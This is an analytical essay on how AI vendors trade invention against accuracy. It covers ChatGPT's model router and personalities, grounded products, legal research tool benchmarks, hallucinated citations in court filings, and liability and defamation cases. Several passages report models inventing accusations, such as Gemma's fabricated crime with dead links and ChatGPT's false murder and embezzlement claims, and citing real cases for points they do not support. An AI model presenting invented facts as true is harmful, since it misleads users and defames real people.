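ChatGPT's selector eventually moved the same way. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router, software that sent hard questions to a model that reasons before answering and easy ones to a faster model. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%, according to figures from Sam Altman quoted by Willison (2025). Willison points out that few people had used the old menu to switch models. Easier access may explain some of the rise, but the increase among Plus subscribers is hard to explain unless many of them had simply stayed with the default model.

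Some users wanted control back, and OpenAI soon restored manual modes, although Altman expected most people to want Auto (The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*). On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for free users and those on its cheap Go plan, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes the change as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts more weight on users' impatience, because people have learned to expect that faster means better.

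By late 2026, most paying customers also had to choose the thinking level themselves. OpenAI says that on the Plus and Pro plans, the Instant setting doesn't move to a higher level for a complex request, even if the user writes "think harder", though ChatGPT can still switch for safety reasons. Business customers have a setting that turns on automatic thinking. In large organisations, an administrator may decide instead. For a time in 2026, OpenAI let Enterprise administrators redirect the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model, though employees could still select the larger one manually.

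A router could in principle save everyone from having to choose between invention and accuracy, but OpenAI's router sorted requests by difficulty. "Name a study on adhesives for fragile skin" looks like a simple request, but a wrong answer could do harm. A plot for a murder mystery may need long reasoning and contain no facts. To serve both kinds of customer, a router would have to estimate how much harm an error would do, which often depends on what the user plans to do with the answer.

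### Personalities

OpenAI also offers a choice of tone and style. It added the Professional, Candid and Quirky personalities in November 2025 and separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji that December, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists the same four controls a year later. None of them sets how readily the model guesses or how inventive its ideas can be.

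OpenAI recommends ChatGPT's Quirky personality for brainstorming and creative writing, and Efficient for direct answers with "occasional citations". These resemble Bing's Creative and Precise modes. But OpenAI says a personality changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do, and doesn't govern every piece of work the user requests. An email or a piece of code should be written in the style that suits it. A novelist who selects Quirky should therefore expect livelier conversation about her chapter, but not necessarily a more inventive chapter.

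OpenAI's sample answers suggest that a personality setting can change an answer's content as well as its style. Asked whether someone could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the Default personality answers "maybe", Efficient "possible but limited" and Candid "not really". Asked whether ants farm fungi, Quirky adds that they were already doing so while dinosaurs were wandering around. That claim is doubtful, because biologists date the start of ant farming to about the time the dinosaurs died out, or somewhat later. The Efficient answer doesn't mention dates. These samples are illustrations, not test results, and a pharmacy would want to know how often a playful style adds doubtful claims.

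An extra model takes more work to maintain than a personality, as GPT-4o showed. OpenAI withdrew it when it launched GPT-5, then restored it because some Plus and Pro subscribers wanted more time to move over work such as "creative ideation" (OpenAI, 2026). It retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*, which notes that every additional model needs its own support, evaluation and safety monitoring.

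That 0.1% is a poor measure of the demand for invention, because only subscribers could select GPT-4o, they had to look for it in a menu, and some of them wanted its warmth rather than its ideas. The figure does explain why OpenAI retired the model. In the announcement, the company promised improvements to "personality and creativity" in the models that everyone else was using, so it was trying to meet the demand through the default.

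### Products with their own sources

Businesses that want accuracy can buy a product that restricts where its answers come from. Google's NotebookLM, which launched in 2023, answers from documents that the user supplies and links its statements to passages in them. It runs on Gemini, the same family of models that Google's general chatbot uses. The medical-device firm could load its laboratory reports and check each sentence against the linked passage.

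In August 2023, Parakhin said that Microsoft offered businesses a version of Bing's search-based answers, but that it was "pretty pricey" because each answer needed several model calls as well as searches. Only a few companies had used it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023). Since then, the large suppliers have made grounding a standard feature. In January 2025, Anthropic introduced a feature that splits a developer's documents into sentences and links each claim to the sentences that support it. Amazon sells a filter that scores how well an answer agrees with its source and blocks it if the score is below a threshold the developer chooses, so an agency and a pharmacy can use the same model with different thresholds.

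Products for particular professions mostly add sources and tools to a general model. Anthropic's 2025 product for financial firms connects Claude to market data providers. OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, licenses articles from medical journals. Harvey, a legal software company, began with OpenAI's models, worked with OpenAI on a version trained further on case law, and later added models from Anthropic and Google. Buyers still have to check the output, since legal products built this way also make errors.

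Bloomberg took the more expensive route in 2023 and trained its own model from scratch, with financial text making up about half of the training data. Researchers soon found that GPT-4, a general model, did better on several financial tasks. The next general model can outperform a specialised one, which may be one reason so many companies now rent a general model and give it specialised sources.

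Separate training seems most worthwhile for fiction. Attaching documents can give a model facts it lacks, but it can't restore the variety that post-training has removed from the model's stories. In 2025 Sudowrite, which makes software for novelists, released Muse, a model it had trained for fiction. NovelAI trained Meta's Llama 3 further on texts it had selected. Many roleplayers nevertheless manage with general open-weight models.

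| Product | Does the model differ? | What else differs? |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's three modes (2023) | Yes, in training, and Balanced used a mix | Instructions |
| ChatGPT's thinking levels | Only for some plans and for the Pro level | Time spent reasoning |
| ChatGPT's personalities | No difference in ability, according to OpenAI | Instructions about style |
| NotebookLM | No, it uses Gemini | The user's documents, links to passages |
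| Grounding features | No | Sources, automatic checks |
| Legal, medical and financial products | Sometimes, through extra training | Licensed sources, data connections, checks |
| Fiction models | Yes | Writing tools, often looser content limits |

### The wrong customers for Gemma

Selling separate products fails if people use one meant for somebody else. Google makes Gemma, a family of small open-weight models, for developers to build on. It also offered Gemma in AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's models by typing into a chat box.

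In November 2025, Google withdrew Gemma from that site after Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, complained in a letter to the company's chief executive. When asked whether anyone had accused her of a serious crime, Gemma had made up an accusation, set it in a 1987 election campaign, and supplied links that led to error pages or unrelated articles. The campaign actually took place in 1998. Blackburn called the answer defamation, not a harmless hallucination.

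Google replied that it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, and that it had never intended the model as a consumer tool. It kept Gemma available to developers through its API.

The withdrawal removed the chat interface but didn't change the model. A developer could still have built a chatbot on Gemma without adding sources or checks, and it could have given the public the same false answer. Google's distinction between developers and consumers also doesn't match the difference in what people want. A developer may value a small model that writes fluently and costs little to run, but doesn't want it to invent crimes any more than the senator does. A model that answered "I don't know" to factual questions like this one would have protected people who had never heard of the distinction, even though Google could reasonably say that Gemma was the wrong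 tool for such questions.

### People who never choose

Most users of a general chatbot stay with the default model, so the accuracy of the answers they get depends on the default the company chooses. In May 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5.5 Instant, which it described as more accurate and more personal. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the new model went to all users, but paying users could keep the old model for three months.

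A later update improved the free default too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for Free and Go users, while subscribers to more expensive plans can use the larger Sol models. On financial, medical and legal prompts that required factual detail, OpenAI found that answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. The free model therefore got most of the improvement. At least on this measure, OpenAI evidently didn't hold back its cheaper product to sell the more expensive one, as IBM did with its slow printer.

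A careful mode can't help the average user as much as a more accurate default can. Suppose a default model gets 10% of answers wrong, a careful mode gets 2% wrong, and 15% of people choose the careful mode, as with Bing's Precise. The overall error rate falls only from 10% to 8.8%. Cutting the default's errors by 62% would instead lower the overall rate to 3.8%, without anyone having to switch modes.

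Separate modes do better in this comparison if the people who choose the careful mode have the most to lose. If each of their errors does ten times as much harm as anyone else's, the careful mode cuts total harm by about half. A law firm with a lot to lose may well shop around for a grounded product, but someone who asks ChatGPT about a new prescription is less likely to choose the careful mode, because they may not know that the answer depends on a setting.

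Separate products can also change the default for the customers who stay. In the earlier voting example, ratings favoured bold invention once more than two thirds of raters wanted ideas. Suppose 70 of a chatbot's 100 customers want ideas, and the company's raters reflect that mix. If 25 of the 70 move to a fiction product, 45 of the remaining 75 customers, or 60%, still want ideas. That is below two thirds, so training on ratings that reflect the new mix would favour the grounded answer with marked guesses, even though most of the remaining customers would prefer the bold one.

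## What happened when businesses put these models to work?

Several large companies have let researchers measure what a language model adds to their employees' ideas. The best evidence on accuracy comes from law, where opposing lawyers check the output and judges describe the errors in public.

### A new shoe and a misleading spreadsheet

In 2023, researchers from Harvard Business School and other universities tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned each consultant to work without the model, with it, or with it after a short training. One task was to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the work, finished about 25% faster, and got quality scores roughly 40% higher from human graders.

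In a second task, which had a right answer, the consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to choose which of a fictional company's brands to invest in. The researchers made the spreadsheet look complete but included details in the interviews that changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants who worked without GPT-4 got it right, compared with 70% of those who used it and 60% of those who had also had the training. Graders still tended to rate the recommendations written with GPT-4 as better argued, even when they were wrong.

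The graders of the shoe task scored ideas and didn't check facts, so an invented market statistic wouldn't have lowered a score and may not have raised it. The first result therefore doesn't show that hallucination helped. The second shows that GPT-4 can mislead skilled people, but not how often it does so in ordinary consulting, because the researchers designed that task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

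### Proposals at Procter & Gamble

In a later experiment, published in 2025, 776 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing proposals for real problems in their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with one person from research and one from the commercial side. Half had a GPT-4 model. Compared with individuals without the model, pairs without it scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with it 0.37 higher, and pairs with it 0.39 higher. A gain of 0.37 would lift a proposal from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

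One person with the model therefore did at least as well as two people without it. Without the model, researchers mostly proposed technical solutions and commercial staff mostly proposed commercial ones, while people who used it mixed the two. The model seems to have helped by supplying ordinary knowledge from the other department. That knowledge has to be roughly right to be useful, so part of this gain in invention probably depended on accuracy.

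Expert raters judged the written proposals. The experiment didn't track the proposals into production, where a plausible but mistaken claim about a chemical or a supplier would cost money.

### What survives execution

In 2023, researchers at the Wharton School compared 200 product ideas from students with 200 from GPT-4. Online shoppers put their chance of buying at about 40% for the students' products and 47% for the model's, or 49% when the prompt included examples of good ideas. Of the 40 most attractive ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. But raters found the students' ideas slightly more novel. In a 2024 experiment with about 300 story writers, stories by people who had received ideas from GPT-4 got better ratings but resembled one another more.

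Asking shoppers whether they would buy a product doesn't test the product itself. Stanford researchers tested research ideas by having people carry them out. In a first study, experts in language processing had rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In the follow-up, 43 researchers each received one idea at random, from a person or the model, and spent more than 100 hours on average running the project and writing it up. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement and effectiveness, and the model's original lead disappeared.

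One would expect this if some of the ideas had seemed good only because nobody had tried them. Forty-three projects is a small sample, and the model dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. But the result is a reason for caution about every experiment that rated ideas without trying them, including the two with consultants and consumer goods.

None of these studies shows that false content helped. They compared people with and without a model, and a model provides fluent writing, general knowledge and speed as well as mistakes. To isolate the effect of the mistakes, researchers would have to give two groups the same model-written ideas, correct the false claims for one group, and compare what each group eventually produced. Where the study designs do separate correct content from false content, as with the consultants' spreadsheet, the false content did harm.

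### Legal research tools sold as reliable

Lawyers had reason to want a more reliable product after cases invented by ChatGPT reached the courts. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sold research tools that answer from retrieved legal documents. Both companies marketed them confidently, and Thomson Reuters wrote that "we avoid" hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims with 202 legal questions. The researchers, mostly at Stanford, wrote or collected the questions and registered them publicly before running any, so they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question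 into the products between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
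| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | nearly half |

The last column is calculated from the others. "Incomplete" covers refusals, answers that missed the point, and true statements without a citation. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI overall, but mainly because it completed so few answers. Almost half of the answers it did complete were false. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

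The tools rarely invented cases, but they misrepresented real ones. Lexis+ AI presented a rule about car searches as current law, citing a real case that had overturned the rule. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had decided. A lawyer who checked only that the cited cases existed would have missed both errors.

All three tools hallucinated less than plain GPT-4, but the comparison favored them. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", but gave it no documents to cite from. This nearly amounted to asking it to make things up, and a more careful prompt might have narrowed the gap.

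### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI as Thomson Reuters' product, although that tool searches only the company's practice guides, not case law. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the researchers had quoted an executive's claim that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", when he was describing a different product, Westlaw's. The criticism was fair, but the researchers had asked for the Westlaw product several times and Thomson Reuters had refused, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). When they later got access, the Westlaw product hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

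Thomson Reuters then said its own testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it" (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). Customers may well ask easier questions than the researchers did, but a buyer can't check a figure from an internal test, and even 90% accuracy would leave one answer in ten wrong. In a post on a Thomson Reuters site, Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, encouraged customers to compare products for themselves, but a firm with a few dozen sample questions would struggle to tell a 10% error rate from a 17% one.

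LexisNexis also said that its own data suggested a much lower rate. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company says that it never promised perfection, only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". By that definition, the answer about searching cars might pass, because its link would lead to a real case. Buyers who took "hallucination-free" to mean that the case supported the answer expected more than the company had promised.

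### What newer tests add

These results are old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that they predate LexisNexis' Protégé, released in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, which it dates to August 2025. Independent tests of the big vendors' current tools are harder to find, partly because vendors can decline to take part. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from the published parts of a February 2025 comparison by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't opt in to Vals AI's October 2025 test of legal research, and vLex, another large vendor, withdrew before publication.

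The products that remained did well. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that three specialised tools and ChatGPT answered 210 questions with 79% to 81% accuracy, while lawyers working without AI managed 71%. The specialised tools averaged 76% for citing good sources, and ChatGPT scored 70%. The comparison with lawyers is a useful correction to Magesh and colleagues, who had no human baseline. It shows that a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time can still be more accurate than a lawyer working without AI. But vendors that expect a poor result have good reason to withdraw, and lawyers who get a question wrong have usually not cited a case as ruling the opposite of what it did.

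Academics can build similar systems themselves instead of relying on vendors. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, combined two search methods with four models and tested each combination on 317 questions about EU data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one claim that the evidence didn't support. With GPT-5, the rate on data protection questions was 20% with a simple keyword search and 36% with a search based on meaning. A business can therefore change the error rate considerably by changing the search method and keeping the same model. The figures need some caution, though. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the rate is 8% for unsupported claims but 17% for claims that the evidence contradicts, even though the second count is stricter and should never exceed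 the first.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do when the correct ruling isn't among the options. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several rulings it relied on. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right ruling with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six general models still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions, even though they had an explicit way to abstain. Most were small, cheap versions with little time to reason, so flagship models may do better.

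Demir also tried accepting an answer only when a second, much cheaper model agreed. Wrong citations from Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, while unnecessary referrals to a human rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation does k times as much harm as an unnecessary check, the total costs are

18.4k + 3.0 without the second model, and 9.4k + 12.7 with it

These are equal at k = 9.7/9.0, or about 1.08. A law firm should use the second model if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than a wasted lookup, and it surely is. The check happens outside the general model, so an advertising agency that uses the same model loses nothing.

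### Invented citations in court

Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has tracked decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

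Robert reports that the number of cases is now falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and says that hallucinations aren't a major problem, "all things considered".

The fall may be smaller than it looks. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Only about 712 of those were in the database when 2025 ended, so Charlotin must have found about 230 later. If recent decisions are as slow to turn up, the third quarter's total will keep rising, and the drop of 86 since the first quarter could shrink or disappear.

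The count isn't an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. Use is growing, though. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If Charlotin's quarterly totals held steady while use grew, the risk per AI-assisted filing would be falling.

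Most cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill, which sells legal data, counted the American entries in October 2026 and found 885 of these and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts named a tool in only 117 of the 587. They named ChatGPT or a GPT model in about 57 of those, and a product sold to lawyers in roughly 30 to 40. In one, *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains with tools from "trusted legal technology providers".

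Some errors involve a real authority cited for a point it doesn't support. In October 2026, Demir counted 933 matters with this kind of error, out of the 2,203 then in the database. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same fault in Westlaw's and Lexis' tools. A tool asked about temporary insanity in Missouri might give a sensible-sounding answer and cite a real case that doesn't contain that answer. Free software can now check whether a case exists, but as Hicks notes, someone still has to read the case to learn whether it supports the argument.

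Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that greater accuracy can make the remaining errors more dangerous, because people stop checking. The court data are compatible with this but can't establish it, because misused cases were common in legal briefs long before AI.

### How buyers responded

Lawyers have mostly kept using the models, under added rules that make people responsible for checking the output but don't restrict the tools themselves. California requires its courts to adopt policies that address hallucinated output, and Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouch that its quotations and citations are not fabricated.

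Salesforce's chief executive had called hallucinations "lies". In late 2025, The Information reported that the company's executives had become less confident in language models over the previous year, and that the company was building more fixed rules into Agentforce, its product for automating customer service. One customer, the home security company Vivint, had instructed its agent to send a satisfaction survey after each conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't. The fix was an ordinary program that always sends the survey. Salesforce also introduced Agent Script, a language in which a business specifies which steps must follow fixed logic and which the model may handle freely.

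Such rules let a business keep the model's fluency for conversation and remove its discretion where a mistake would matter, much as a pharmacy might use software to check that its leaflets have loaded. The missed survey was an omission rather than a hallucination, so the episode is evidence that buyers want predictability, which is broader than factual accuracy. Salesforce sells the rules, so it has an interest in telling customers that they need them.

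Surveys support the same broad reading. In LangChain's 2025 survey of people who build AI agents, about a third named quality as the main obstacle to deploying them, more than named any other obstacle. "Quality" included tone and consistency as well as accuracy. About 60% of those who evaluated their agents used human review. In a McKinsey survey the same year, nearly a third of respondents reported that inaccurate AI output had harmed their organisation.

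Inaccuracy is less prominent among the reasons companies give for stopping projects. S&P Global found in 2025 that 42% of the companies it surveyed had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year before. Respondents mainly cited costs, data privacy and security. But a firm that stops a project because human checking makes it too expensive might give cost as the reason, so these answers can hide a problem with accuracy.

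ChatSee, a vendor, claims that hallucination caused under 10% of the AI failures it analysed. Even if that is right for its own sample, the share depends on how the company separates hallucination from other failures, such as not following instructions. It also covers only failures that somebody noticed, and it doesn't measure how much harm they did. If hallucination causes one failure in ten, but each of those failures does twenty times as much damage as any other, it accounts for 20/(20 + 9), or about 69%, of the total harm.

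### Who pays for the error?

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could book a flight and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's rules didn't allow. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument, which it summarized as a claim that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't establish whether the chatbot ran on a large language model, and the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release. But it held the airline responsible for the information its website gives customers, and the software's supplier wasn't a party to the case.

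Deloitte's Australian firm lost more. It wrote a report for the government on the automated system that penalises welfare recipients, and a university researcher found invented references and a made-up quotation from a judge in it. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud. The firm gave up the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587 or about 22% of the A$440,000 contract, according to an essay written by Claude and published in Hetzscholdt's newsletter. Nothing in the public account suggests that Microsoft or OpenAI refunded anything.

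In American courts, the lawyer pays. By Vaquill's count, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, among entries that recorded an amount. These sums include both penalties and orders to pay the other side's fees.

Customers bear such costs largely because of their contracts. In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI warned users not to rely on the output as their sole source of truth, and limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. A lawyer on a $20 monthly plan who had to pay $3,000 could thus recover at most $240, even if a court found OpenAI at fault. Agreements with businesses commonly limit liability to about a year's fees, though the largest customers can negotiate.

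AI companies could take on more of the risk of wrong answers, as they have with copyright. Business customers wanted protection from copyright claims, and since 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all promised, with conditions, to defend them against certain claims that the models' output infringes copyright. The companies haven't made a comparable general promise about false output. Wrong answers may be harder to insure, because they are more frequent and the damage depends on how the customer uses them.

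A contract that limits the model maker's liability can greatly change its incentives. The 90% confidence threshold given earlier applies when customers discover every error, each error costs nine times what a right answer earns, and the maker bears the full loss. If the contract leaves the maker with a tenth of the loss, the threshold falls to 47%. If the maker bears none, guessing is always profitable. Customers who leave after an error also cost the maker money, so its real loss is unlikely to be zero, but losing a $240 subscription is a much weaker deterrent than a $110,000 penalty.

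### People who never agreed to the terms

Someone whom a model defames isn't bound by a contract with its maker, so a defamation suit could make the maker pay directly for the model's error. Results so far are mixed. In 2025, a Georgia court dismissed a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the claim hadn't believed it, Walters had shown no damage, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that its output could be wrong. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta the same year over false statements by its chatbot, and they settled that summer, with Starbuck agreeing to advise the company on political bias. A Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, sued Google over an AI-written search summary that it said had driven away customers. Its case is a stronger test than Walters' because losses of that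 kind can be proved.

European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, which gives people another way to challenge what a model invents about them. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to a regulator in 2024 that ChatGPT kept giving wrong birthdays for a public figure instead of saying that it didn't know. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could block information about the person but couldn't correct it. In 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, for a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of his children. The legal demand in the birthday case was that the model abstain when it lacks the fact, which is almost exactly what OpenAI's researchers later wanted benchmarks to encourage.

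Li and colleagues show that European regulators already treat accuracy as a central requirement for generative AI. However, a better average score does not help a person falsely accused of murder, and the researchers worry that companies will meet the requirement by improving scores while leaving subtler distortions alone.

### Did any of this change a default?

The clearest response to complaints protected only a handful of people. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names. These included Jonathan Turley, a law professor it had falsely accused of sexual harassment, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. OpenAI didn't explain most of the names, but the most likely reason is a filter added after complaints. Blocking the names also prevented true statements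 about these people, and it didn't make the model less likely to invent crimes for others.

In the Norwegian case, noyb reported that ChatGPT had stopped repeating the accusation because it now searched the web for information about people. This was a useful change to the default product, but OpenAI had added search for everybody and for many reasons. After Senator Blackburn complained, Google withdrew Gemma from its public site but did not change the model. Salesforce put rules around the model, and Deloitte corrected its report.

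Demir cites a test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson that found no consistent decline in invented citations over eight generations of ChatGPT models, with GPT-5.1 doing worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. The models should have improved steadily after 2023 if the court cases had pushed OpenAI to train them to be cautious about citations. Charlotin could still be right that better models explain the recent fall in court cases. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and in a biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, newer models fabricated references less often than the average for all the models tested. Web search could also have reduced the number of fake cases that reach a judge, even if the underlying model was just as likely to guess as before.

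OpenAI's more recent tests of its default models on financial, medical and legal prompts suggest that errors in professional work now influence what the company measures. They don't show that a particular customer's losses changed the model. The best-documented case of a customer's needs affecting training is still the case-law model that OpenAI trained with Harvey, which went to Harvey's lawyers while ChatGPT users kept the ordinary model.
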